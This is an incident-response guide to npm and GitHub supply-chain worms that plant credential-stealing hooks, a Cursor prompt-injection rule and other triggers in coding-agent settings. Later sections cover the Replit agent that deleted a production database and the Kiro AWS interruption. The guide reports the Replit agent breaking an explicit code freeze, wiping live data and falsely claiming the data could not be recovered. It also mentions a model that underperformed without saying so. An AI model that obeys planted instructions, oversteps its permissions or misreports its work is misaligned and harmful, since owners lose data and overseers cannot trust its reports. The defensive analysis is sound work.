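On the first day, responders to the TanStack attack got conflicting advice. OSV's advisory recommended replacing every exposed credential immediately and did not mention the service. The security company Socket also advised immediate replacement, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Snyk and Semgrep advised disabling the service first, while Kurmi advised isolating the machine and copying its disk before revoking npm tokens. A team that read only the official advisory could have triggered the deletion by replacing credentials while the service was still running.

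Taken together, the later analyses support this order:

1. **Isolate the machine but leave it switched on.** The service acts when GitHub rejects the token, and a machine with no connection gets no reply at all. Isolation also stops the malware from sending out more data. Switching the machine off would destroy the contents of its memory, which may be evidence.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the disk and the session transcripts, along with the service's own files. In the August worm, one of these recorded when the service started, which helps to date the exposure. The service deletes its files after it runs, and it expires after a day, so this can't wait until next week.
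3. **Disable the service.** Stop the process and remove the entry that restarts it. Snyk's commands for this also delete the service's files, which is why the copying comes first.
4. **Revoke and replace the credentials from a clean machine.** Malware still running on the old machine could steal the new ones. Marinho starts with the npm token, to stop the worm from publishing more packages. As Cline discovered, somebody also has to test that the old credentials no longer work.

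Isolation has to cut the laptop off from the whole network. Blocking only GitHub at a company's web proxy could be risky, because some proxies answer a blocked request with error 403, which the service might treat as a rejection by GitHub. Even full isolation only postpones the danger. If somebody revokes the token while the laptop is offline and then reconnects the laptop with the service still running, the next check will fail and the command will run.

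Before any of this, somebody has to stop colleagues from acting on their own. Infinum messaged all its engineers, telling them not to revoke tokens or kill suspicious processes until the security team had checked their machines. It then used its device management software to search every laptop for the worm's files, and found none. An agent with permission to manage credentials could make the same mistake and may not see a warning sent in the company chat, so the team should pause such agents too.

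The order depends on what triggers the malware. Koi, another security company, analysed an earlier Shai-Hulud worm that deleted the home folder if it could not log in to GitHub, could not create a repository there, and found no GitHub or npm token. Disconnecting the machine early would have helped meet the first two conditions. Responders should check for a published analysis of the malware before they start. If there isn't one, isolating the machine is still the most sensible first step, because it stops the theft and most work on a developer's laptop should have a copy elsewhere.

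### What waiting costs

Attackers can keep using a stolen token while responders copy disks. At Nx, the attackers were deleting workflow records less than an hour after the contributor's 20:43 command, and they last used the token on 16 May. Nx gives the total time as about five days and four hours, but the times in its timeline add up to just over four days. Nx had checked its internal repositories on the night of the attack, found them clear and concluded that it was unaffected.

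On 18 May, somebody used the contributor's account to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor. It was available for about 18 minutes, during which it reached a GitHub employee's machine, and the attackers then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to Hartman. Losing the files on one laptop would have been much less harmful.

However, the safe order need not cause a long delay. Isolating a laptop takes minutes, and once it is offline the service cannot detect that the token has been revoked. One responder can then revoke the token from a clean machine while another copies the disk, provided that the laptop stays offline until the service is removed. Marinho's stricter rule, to clean the machine before touching any credential, gives more protection if the team may have missed another infected machine. But that rule is hard to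 justify if the clean-up will take all day and the token can publish software to thousands of users.

Immediate revocation is still right in several situations:

- **The credential came from a temporary build machine.** Many pipelines discard the machine after each job, so there are no personal files to protect. Kurmi advises replacing all of a pipeline's secrets at once. A build machine that the company keeps running between jobs needs isolating first.
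- **An attacker is already using the credential.** A team can restore a home folder from a backup, but it can't get back source code that somebody has copied.
- **Nobody can reach the machine.** If a contractor's infected laptop is online and its owner doesn't answer the phone, the team has to accept the risk to the laptop.
- **The malware does not watch that credential.** Once analysts have established that the service checks only a GitHub token, there is no reason to delay revoking cloud keys.

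Waiting 24 hours for the service to expire would avoid the deletion, but it is a poor alternative because it would give the thieves a day to use every credential they had taken.

### OpenAI's signing certificates

The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. From there, the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and stole a limited number of credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) lists isolation as the first containment step, then ending user sessions, replacing all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricting code deployment. It gives no times, so outsiders can't tell how quickly or in exactly what order OpenAI took these steps. OpenAI found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no effect on customer data.

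The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A signature lets a phone or computer confirm who made an app, so a thief with the certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. But revoking the Mac certificate immediately could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps. OpenAI set the revocation for 12 June, a month after the attack, to give users time to update.

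OpenAI also reduced the risk during that month by arranging to stop any new notarisation with the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's process for checking Mac apps, and macOS by default blocks apps that have not passed it. OpenAI looked through past notarisations for software it did not recognise, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse. Other teams can do the same when revocation would itself cause harm, by restricting what the stolen credential can do, watching for its use, and setting a date for revoking it.

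OpenAI had been introducing a setting that blocks packages published too recently, but the two devices did not have it yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented them from downloading the malicious package.

### The credential Grafana missed

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had less success with its first response. The malware ran on its build machines at 19:21 on 11 May, within about a minute of TanStack's first malicious release. Grafana replaced the credentials it thought had leaked. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) admits that the company missed one because its data at the time suggested it had found them all.

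Sixty hours later, on the morning of 14 May, an attacker used a Grafana automation account called grafana-delivery-bot to make a malicious commit. That afternoon the attacker started copying repositories, and eventually took all of them. Much of Grafana's code is public, but the private repositories held internal tools, operational information and business contacts' names and email addresses. Grafana's security team learned of the theft on 16 May from a ransom demand, which the company refused to pay.

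Grafana's second response was much broader. Within four hours of confirming the compromise, it had suspended every GitHub application, including those it had no particular reason to suspect. Late on 17 May, it confirmed that the last potentially accessible credential had been replaced or suspended, then froze non-critical code changes for eight days. Staff scanned 1,200 repositories and checked the permissions of 280 GitHub applications.

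The malware could read every secret in a GitHub build machine's memory, including those that GitHub hides in its logs, so the logs can't show which ones it stole. A team's first list should therefore cover everything the affected jobs could have used, including the accounts of bots and GitHub applications, and the team should treat it all as stolen.

Grafana also hired the security company Mandiant to check its conclusions, and gave the firm access to its logs. Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public code or in the production code delivered to users. This finding is narrower than Grafana's statement that nobody altered its codebase. Grafana's timeline includes the malicious commit of 14 May and the removal, three days later, of changes made through the compromised accounts. The changes apparently never reached users, but a company's internal repositories need the same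 check because its build pipeline and agents read them.

### A true attestation on a malicious package

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations. Kurmi calls Mini Shai-Hulud the first documented npm worm to produce them. The attestation he examined identifies TanStack's router repository, its main branch, its release workflow and the exact run. These details were accurate because the malware had published the package from inside that run.

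An attestation is therefore evidence of where a package came from, but it cannot show that the pipeline did only what the maintainers intended or that the source code was safe. The keyv release in August also had a valid attestation, but the legitimate workflow had built source code that already contained the malware.

Snyk recommends limiting trusted publishing to one workflow file on one branch. This stops an attacker from publishing through another workflow, but it would not have stopped this attack. TanStack's records show that npm accepted the packages as coming from the release workflow on the main branch, which such a rule would allow.

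Other checks would have caught the packages. The run named in the attestation had failed its tests and skipped the publishing step, so it should not have published anything. One infected package was 3.7 times its normal unpacked size. It also had a 2.3 MB file that was not in its file list and a new dependency from a GitHub address instead of npm. A company's package proxy could hold releases with changes like these for review, even if the attestation is valid.

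A missing attestation is still a useful warning, as it was with Cline's unauthorised release, and responders can use a valid one to find the workflow run they need to examine.

### When an agent does the installing

None of these victims has said that a coding agent installed the malicious package. The attacker put the name "claude" and a made-up email address on one commit, which is another reason not to identify an agent from a commit's author line. Agents matter here because they install packages the same way as the people and build machines that the worm infected, and agents often do so with nobody watching.

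Grafana's build machines show how little time there can be to respond. An agent that installs only the exact versions in an existing lockfile would have avoided the new releases. But an agent often adds or updates a package, or deletes the lockfile to get past an error, and may then install a version released a minute earlier. Several agents working overnight could infect several machines before anyone reads a warning.

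The session transcript would probably not reveal the infection. The malicious dependency was optional and was designed to report a failure after its code had run, so npm discarded it and continued the installation. An agent would have seen an apparently normal installation and reported success. Responders can use the transcript to find when the agent installed the package, but they need network and process logs to see what the package did.

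Transcripts are also valuable to attackers, as the attack on Cursor showed. Snyk found that the worm looked for Claude Code's saved sessions, so after an infection responders have to search the machine's old transcripts and replace any secrets they find there too. The worm also changed agent settings to run its code again in later sessions, so reinstalling a clean package does not make the project safe to open.

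The most useful precaution is a minimum age for new packages. Infinum estimates that the community caught most of the campaign's infected versions within 12 to 36 hours, and that a 24-hour wait would have kept out the majority. The company's package proxy should enforce the wait, just as it should block malicious packages. Urgent security fixes will sometimes need an exception, which a person should approve.

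## Miasma: infection that stays in agent configuration files

The worm in the TanStack attack added a command to the coding agent's settings, so a developer who deleted the malicious package could still run the worm again by starting the agent. In June 2026, a descendant called Miasma wrote such commands directly into projects on GitHub, including one of Microsoft's, and could infect developers who had never installed a malicious package.

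### How the commands got into settings files

Many editors and coding agents can run commands automatically. A VS Code project can define tasks that start when someone opens its folder. Claude Code has hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as the start of a session. Teams use both for routine chores like checking tool versions.

Attackers used the editor feature first. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files*, a group aligned with North Korea had been using VS Code tasks this way since late 2025, in a campaign that reached more than 1,900 public repositories.

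The first reported use against coding agents came on 29 April 2026, in four malicious npm packages for building SAP business software. The malware stole GitHub tokens and used them to commit a VS Code task and a Claude Code hook to the victims' own repositories. SafeDep's *Mini Shai Hulud and SAP Compromise* (2026) shows that it could write to up to 50 branches. StepSecurity called this "one of the first" attacks to use coding agents' settings to persist and spread, according to The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026).

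Miasma appeared about a month later, built on the worm code that became public in May. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* dates the first wave to 1 June, when the worm infected 32 Red Hat packages on npm. On 3 June it infected 57 more packages and also began pushing commits directly to GitHub repositories.

### One program and five ways to start it

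One of those commits went to mantine-datatable, a library for showing tables on web pages. Its title described a dependency update, but it added no dependencies. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found that it added a 4.3 MB program that steals credentials, and five triggers for it:

- a hook that runs the program when a Claude Code session starts
- the same hook for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent
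- a rule for Cursor, which tells the agent that it must run the program to set up the project
- a VS Code task that runs the program when somebody opens the folder
- a replacement for the project's test command, so that `npm test` runs the program too

Only the Cursor rule is a prompt injection, because it depends on a model following an instruction, which the model might refuse to do. The hooks involve no model and run before the developer has typed a prompt.

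Cloning an infected project is safe because it only copies files, but opening the project can run the malicious program. In *ChainDrop*, an analysis of the August attack on keyv, Fogel (2026) writes that whether it runs depends on the tool, its version, company policy and whether the developer has marked the folder as trusted. Responders should therefore treat any machine that opened the project as exposed, then look for signs that the program ran, such as an unexpected download of Bun, the JavaScript runtime that the malware uses.

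Uninstalling the package doesn't remove the hooks, because npm deletes only the package's own files and its entries in the project's dependency lists. Suppose the font package in the online shop's invoice feature carried the worm. The worm steals the developer's GitHub token and commits the hooks to the shop's repository. After the developer uninstalls the package, the hooks remain as ordinary project files, and a colleague pulls them with the morning's other changes. When the colleague starts Claude Code, the worm steals their token too. For mantine-datatable, there was nothing to uninstall because its published npm package was clean.

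The worm can also hide outside the project. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes malware that searches the developer's home folder for AI tool settings and adds its command after any existing hooks. Those hooks keep working, so nothing looks wrong. The user settings apply to every project on the machine and remain after the developer deletes and re-clones the infected project.

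Responders should search the settings of every tool the company uses, whether or not a report names it. On 9 June somebody published what appears to be Miasma's full code. Dataminr (2026) counted 15 coding agents among its targets, far more than researchers had seen it use. The code also targets the settings that connect agents to outside tools. Its documentation marks some other features as broken or untested, so it is uncertain how many of the 15 agents it could successfully target.

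### The commit to Azure/durabletask

Microsoft's durabletask project, which helps programs run long, multi-step jobs, suffered two attacks in under three weeks. On 19 May, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to upload three malicious versions of its Python package to PyPI within 35 minutes. On 5 June, an attacker pushed a malicious commit to its GitHub repository, Azure/durabletask. Kurmi (2026) reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that both attacks used the same contributor's account.

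The commit added the credential stealer and settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. It changed no source code, though its message described a code change. It was falsely dated 9 March 2020 and included a tag to keep the build pipeline from running.

A few hours later, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four of Microsoft's organisations, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* found that they all went down within 105 seconds, which suggests that an automated system disabled them. One held functions-action, which other companies' build pipelines use to deploy software to Azure, so those deployments stopped working. Disabling a shared repository contains an infection quickly, but a team that does it should be ready to tell outside users how to deploy in the meantime.

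A Microsoft representative first guessed that functions-action had broken GitHub's policies, for example on malware or phishing. Twelve minutes later, the representative instead blamed an "internal management issue", although GitHub's notice cited a violation of its terms of service. Microsoft later told BleepingComputer that it had removed the repositories over "potential malicious content" (Toulas, 2026, *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*). It restored all 73 and notified a small number of customers.

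GitHub disabled 73 repositories, but fewer may have carried the worm. SafeDep names two of them, Azure/durabletask and Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning, as infected. ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant* found nothing in the public record establishing that the disabled repositories as a group contained the files that target coding agents.

### What the reused account suggests about the May clean-up

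OpenSourceMalware called the June attack "the same wound reopening" and thought that whoever held the credentials in May plausibly still had them. Microsoft has not confirmed this, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*. The reused account is good evidence that something was still wrong, but it fits two explanations. The May clean-up may have missed a credential, or the contributor may have run the malware again afterwards and had a new one stolen.

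The credentials involved make the first explanation plausible. The May uploads needed a PyPI token, while SafeDep says the June attacker used a GitHub personal access token. Replacing the PyPI token was the obvious fix in May, but it would not have revoked the GitHub token.

The evidence about mantine-datatable is firmer. In May its maintainer replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops from scratch. GitHub's logs show that the June attacker still used a token from 17 January, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*. The maintainer had authorised GitHub's command-line tool to use his account, and every new login or machine had received its own token under that authorisation. Revoking one token left the others working, so he would have had to revoke the whole authorisation to disable them all.

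He did more than most developers would have, but overlooking one authorisation undid his work. For every account that an attacker has used, responders should list the authorised apps as well as the passwords, keys and tokens. Dataminr found a file-deleting service in Miasma's code, as in the TanStack attack, so responders should follow the same safe order when revoking this access.

### Clean main branches and infected side branches

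SafeDep published a list of 123 infected repositories on 5 June and checked them again on 11 June. Eighty-six still carried the program, 21 were clean, and 16 were no longer publicly visible. Most of the clean ones belonged to well-known projects or companies.

Some owners had tried to clean up but stopped too early. The maintainers of metersphere/helm-chart, part of a software-testing platform, removed the malicious files from the main branch on 8 June. Three days later the program was still on three other branches, and any developer who switched to one of them could have started it.

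Author names and dates on commits were little help in finding the copies. SafeDep catalogued 808 malicious commits, and all but three carried the name and email address of a real maintainer. They were dated from 2013 to 2026 to blend in with each branch's history. The worm also rebuilt its program for each victim, so a search for one exact file would miss most copies.

SafeDep searched every branch for a file called .github/setup.js, which no legitimate project is likely to have. That worked for Miasma, but the August attack used other file names, so responders should also list every automatic command on every branch and read whatever it runs. They can do this without opening the project in an editor by running `git clone --no-checkout`, which downloads the history without writing the project's files, and then using Git to print individual files as text. If an AI scanner refuses to read a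 file, a person should look at it. Tenable found malware that began with text about weapons, apparently to provoke such refusals.

The usual command for undoing a change, `git revert`, deletes the files in a new commit but leaves the program in the project's history. SafeDep recommends instead resetting each branch to the commit before the infection and asking GitHub to delete whatever remains. Before the reset, responders should save an isolated copy of the infected repository as evidence. The reset also discards any legitimate work added since the infection, so somebody has to review that work and put it back.

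### What to check and what to compare it with

A known-good copy is one that the team can trace to a time before the exposure window, or to a source that the attacker could not change. The window starts when the attacker could first write to the file, which may be weeks before the first malicious commit. GitHub's own record of when each commit arrived is better evidence of timing than the commit dates, which the attacker can forge.

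| What to check | What could remain there | What a known-good copy would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project settings, including test and install commands | A command that runs when somebody opens or tests the project | A version from before the window in which the team can explain every automatic command |
| User settings in the home folder | A command that runs in every project | A new file from the company's standard set-up |
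| Instruction files and skills | Text directing the agent to run something or hide it | A version from before the window that a person has read in full |
| Plugins and editor extensions | Code that runs with the developer's rights | A new download that matches a hash confirmed by the publisher |
| Tool connections | An attacker's server, or a tool description that changed after approval | The approved list of servers, versions and descriptions |
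| Stored memory | False facts or instructions saved in an earlier session | An empty memory, or an export from before the window |
| Caches | Tampered dependencies | An empty cache, refilled from a checked lockfile |
| Scheduled tasks and background services | A program that returns after a restart | The list from a newly built machine of the same type |
| Other branches | Further copies under false names and dates | The last commit that GitHub received before the window |
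| Clones and forks | Old commits that somebody could push back | A new clone of the cleaned repository |

Tenable advises teams to require a review of every change to these configuration files, record the files' hashes, and check the hashes before an agent starts work. This would make the first and third rows much quicker to check. Teams have to keep the hashes outside the project, because an attacker who can change a settings file could also change a list of hashes stored beside it. They also have to record the hashes before any infection, because a hash recorded afterward would match the malicious version and the check would pass.

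The evidence for the memory row comes from experiments, and no published analysis of Miasma describes it writing to an agent's memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews studies in which text in a document or repository led an assistant to save a false memory that resurfaced in later sessions. Clearing the memory is slightly inconvenient for the team, but worthwhile if the agent has read an attacker's text.

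Instruction files can change without a commit. In a 2026 test, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* showed that a malicious dependency could redirect OpenAI's Codex by altering its instruction file. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. That is fair for the initial break-in, since a malicious dependency can already run code. The altered file matters more during clean-up, because deleting the dependency does not restore it. Git may not be tracking the file, so responders have to search the project folder as well as the commit history.

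### Why replacing the model does not end the incident

Matsuoka argues that switching to another model is not enough after an agent has behaved badly. In a hypothetical example, a company's coding agents share a skill or memory record that contains a dormant malicious rule. Replacing the model leaves that skill or record in place, and the new model will read it. Proof that a model's files are untampered doesn't cover the memory, startup files, skills and settings around it. Matsuoka found no public case of the whole scenario, which ends with many agents destroying data at once.

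Miasma needs no dormant rule. Its hooks run before any model receives a prompt, so changing the model would not affect them. Switching coding agents might not help either, because the mantine-datatable commit had triggers for three agents. A more cautious model might refuse to follow the Cursor rule, but the rule would still be there for the next model.

### A test for calling a project clean

A team should call a project clean only when it can answer yes to all six of these questions:

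1. **Has somebody checked every branch?** The check covers the known malicious files and all automatic commands, and nobody opened the project in an editor or agent to do it.
2. **Does everything in the table match a known-good copy?** If no such copy exists, the team has rebuilt the item from nothing. "It looks normal" is not a match.
3. **Have the old credentials stopped working?** Somebody has tested them, as Cline learned to do, and has revoked the app authorisations behind them.
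4. **Has the team dealt with every old copy and every exposed machine?** Developers have deleted their old clones, and the team has rebuilt each machine that opened the project or can show that the program never ran there.
5. **Does a new clone stay quiet?** On a disposable machine with no real credentials, somebody opens the project in each tool the team uses, runs the tests, and records every program that starts and every connection it makes. This can't replace the other checks, because Miasma's code looks for security products and avoids Russian-language systems, so it may behave differently on a test machine.
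6. **Is the answer to the first question still yes a week later?** A forgotten clone or an unrevoked token could have put the files back.

If any answer is no or unknown, coding agents remain barred from the project, and developers who need to read its code use GitHub's website or a plain text viewer.

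## The Replit database deletion: what an agent says about its own actions

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database. No attacker was involved, so investigators had no malicious code to analyze, unlike in the TanStack and Miasma worm incidents. The first explanation came from the agent, and part of it was false. The agent told the owner that the data could not be recovered, but the owner recovered it the next day.

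### The freeze and the deletion

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out Replit, a website where an agent writes, runs and publishes apps. His app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. After about nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the directive in force, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the real records.

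Accounts differ on several details. NDTV's report says the agent deleted a code base, but the post it quotes from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, refers to data in the production database. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* says that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the eleven warnings seem to be about 4,000 fictional people the agent had created.

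The usual figures for the loss are 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr gives these figures, and Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) gives rounded versions of them. But Tom's Hardware attributes the figures to the agent's admission, and none of these accounts mentions a separate count of the restored records.

The deletion was possible because Replit apps then used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr says this never occurred to the team.

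### The rollback that worked

Replit has a rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent told Lemkin that rollback did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of his database. On 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. Both could be right, since he used a Replit feature.

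Lemkin called the agent's behaviour lying, and SaaStr describes an attempt to conceal the deletion. The false statement about rollback could have come from missing documentation instead, since a model can answer confidently about a feature even without documentation for it. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

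Either way, a wrong answer about backups can make a temporary loss permanent. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan now get seven days of history for a production database. A customer who believed the agent for eight days would no longer be able to restore the deleted data. Responders should check recovery options in the vendor's documentation or with its support staff, and stop the agent from writing to the database in the meantime. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

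### What Replit changed

On 20 July Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, and SaaStr says the agent can reach only the development one by default. Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation, improved its restore function and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. Replit does not seem to have published the post-mortem, so outsiders have no log of the commands the agent ran.

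Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it works whatever the model does. The code freeze was only a text instruction, so it depended on the model following it. On 20 July Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on platforms like Replit, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode solves this.

Recovery has also become slightly easier to get wrong. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and restoring a production database requires a separate procedure. A customer who clicks the rollback button and still sees empty tables could wrongly conclude that the data is lost.

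### Why an explanation is a lead to check

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model generates an answer from the question and whatever remains in the session, rather than retrieving a stored reason. The answer may be correct, especially if the relevant commands are still in the session, but the wording of the question can shape it.

When Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", the agent agreed and listed its offences. Its agreement added little, because the question already included the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". People often explain mistakes that way, and a model trained on human writing can produce the phrase whether or not anything like panic occurred.

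An agent's explanation can also leave out things that mattered. In a long session, the agent's software may have condensed the early messages, so the model no longer has the full original instruction. The model may not mention a line in a configuration file that influenced it. Because a model's output varies, asking again may produce a different reason. An agent's silence is no more reliable as evidence. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

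The useful approach is to break the explanation into separate claims and find a record that could prove each one wrong:

| What the agent wrote | What could check it | What is publicly known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It deleted the production database | The database and its logs | True: Lemkin and Masad both confirm it |
| It destroyed months of work | The project's history | Doubtful: Lemkin had been building for about nine days, though the contacts may have taken longer to collect |
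| It acted after queries came back empty | The log of its queries and their results | Unknown: nobody has published the log |
| No earlier version of the database survived | An attempt to restore it | False: the rollback worked |

Responders should save the session before questioning the agent, then question a copy that has no access to tools, so that it can't change anything else. Open questions, such as "What happened between 14:00 and 14:10?", suggest less of the answer than Lemkin's did. Asking several fresh copies the same questions shows which parts of the answer vary. A consistent answer could still be wrong, because every copy is the same model reading the same session.

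### Evidence in order of reliability

For establishing what the agent did, the most reliable records are those that neither the model nor its software could have written or altered. A sensible order is:

1. System and network logs stored on another machine. They show which programs ran, which files changed and which connections opened.
2. Version history. It shows the exact change to the code, although commit authors and dates can be false, and Git usually records nothing about rows deleted from a database.
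3. Tool-call logs. The agent's software records each command and its result, so a model's faulty account does not affect them. Tampered software could.
4. Session transcripts. They add the prompts, the files the agent read and its replies. They also mix records with claims. "All tests pass" is only a claim unless the test output is there too.
5. Versions of the model, the agent's software, its instructions and its configuration files. These don't show what happened, but nobody can repeat the task properly without them.
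6. The agent's explanation.

A record near the bottom may still be the best evidence of why something happened. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* points out that defenders using ordinary security logs have to work out the reason themselves. The transcript is therefore usually the better lead on the cause.

Responders should first copy whatever will disappear soonest, regardless of how reliable it is. For coding agents, that is often the session data.

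### What three coding agents record, and for how long

Retention periods for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot range from two days to six years. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Data usage* and *API and data retention*, OpenAI's *Governance*, GitHub's guide to Copilot audit logs, and GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026).

| Agent | Record | Default retention | Main gap |
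| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Transcripts on the developer's machine | 30 days | Plain text on a machine that may be compromised |
| Claude Code | Server copies for Enterprise customers, through the Compliance API | 6 years | Leaves out several ways of using Claude Code |
| Codex | Compliance logs of prompts, responses, user, time and model | Up to 30 days | Leaves out use through an API key |
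| Copilot | Audit log of agent activity on GitHub's website | 180 days | No prompts that developers send from their own machines |
| Copilot | Prompts, responses and tool calls, on request | 48 hours | Only for enterprises whose user accounts GitHub manages for them |

A company can extend the 30-day limit on local Claude Code transcripts with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. The server copies last much longer, but Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* excludes sessions on the web and sessions run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. It also describes the tool content as "web and MCP" (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools). That may not include ordinary shell commands, so a company should run a test session to check.

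Codex's compliance logs cover prompts and responses, but their listed contents do not include command results. If somebody turns on export, Codex can send those results, approval decisions and blocked network requests to a company's own logging system. It also stores session files on the developer's machine, and *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a short script that copies each day's files to central storage. OpenAI advises customers who want more than 30 days of compliance logs to download them continuously, because it cannot recover deleted data.

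Copilot's audit log makes it easy to tell an agent's actions from a person's. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists a field that marks an action as an agent's, a session identifier and the name of the person who started the session. The prompts are harder to get. VS Code's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub* says the editor copies sessions to the developer's GitHub account by default, but nobody else can see them unless the developer shares them, so a security team may have to ask the developer for them. If the company streams session data to its own system, GitHub truncates and flags any entry that would exceed 1 MB, so responders should check for that flag before deciding that a transcript is complete.

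Some records exist only at the vendor. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company may keep a session it has flagged for a policy violation for up to two years, even if the customer's contract otherwise rules out retention. OpenAI has internal security logs that customers cannot delete through its compliance service. Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about ordinary business traffic. The Claude Code page lists 30 days, but according to the newer API page, Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default except for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30 days of retention. When customers use those models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

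Responders should ask the vendor on the first day to preserve what it has, giving the account, the session identifiers and the times.

### Testing a suspected cause when runs vary

Once the evidence suggests a cause, responders can test it by repeating the task. Suppose an agent's log shows that a query returned no results just before the agent deleted a database, and the team suspects that the empty result led to the deletion.

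The team builds a copy of the project with invented records, no real credentials and no connection to live systems. It restores the code, the instructions and the recorded versions of the agent and model, then replays the session up to the last step before the deletion. The query returns nothing in one version of the test, as it did in the incident, and normal records in the other, with everything else the same. Each run starts from a fresh copy because a saved note or changed file could influence the next run. The team defines failure beforehand, for example as any command that deletes or empties a table, and includes every run in the results.

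Suppose the team runs each version five times, and the agent deletes data in two of the runs with the empty result and in none of the others. This is only weak evidence that the empty result contributed to the deletions. If it made no difference, two failures among ten runs would both fall in that group 22 per cent of the time (10 of the 45 possible pairs).

The team therefore starts again, with 20 runs using the empty query result and 20 using normal records. This time the agent deletes data in six of the empty-result runs and in none of the others. If the query result made no difference, all six deletions would fall in the empty-result group only about 1 per cent of the time (38,760 of 3,838,380 possible combinations). This is good evidence that an empty result makes the deletion more likely. It can't prove that the empty result caused the original deletion, since something missing from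 the records may have contributed too.

As with reruns of a package choice, the 20 clean runs with normal records do not show that the agent is safe when queries work. A common way to express the remaining doubt is to find the highest failure rate that would still produce so many clean runs at least 5 per cent of the time:

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rates up to this remain plausible |
| --- | --- |
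| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even 60 clean runs may not be enough, because a failure rate of 5 per cent would mean about ten deletions a month if a company's agents do 200 similar tasks in that time. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work. If the vendor has since changed or withdrawn the model, the runs test the replacement.

Permissions are much easier to test. After revoking the agent's right to delete production data, a team can create an empty dummy table in production and try to delete it with the agent's credentials. The database applies its rules the same way each time, so one refusal is strong evidence that the restriction covers that table, as long as nobody changes the settings. The team still has to check the agent's other credentials and any other route to the data.

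### The AWS interruption and Amazon's reply

A dispute about Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also centred on access settings. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. According to the newspaper's four sources, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, a Reuters story, includes Amazon's reply that the event was brief and caused by user error, "not AI".

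In its published response, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and has since required peer review for production access.

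The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* later added a clarification from an AWS spokesperson, who said the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The newspaper and Amazon therefore still disagree about where that event took place and what it affected.

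Both sides may be right about the December interruption, because they are answering different questions. The permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to or whether an engineer with the same access would have done the same. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". That supports Amazon's case about access, but its post-mortem is internal, and outsiders can't judge the agent's decision without the session records.

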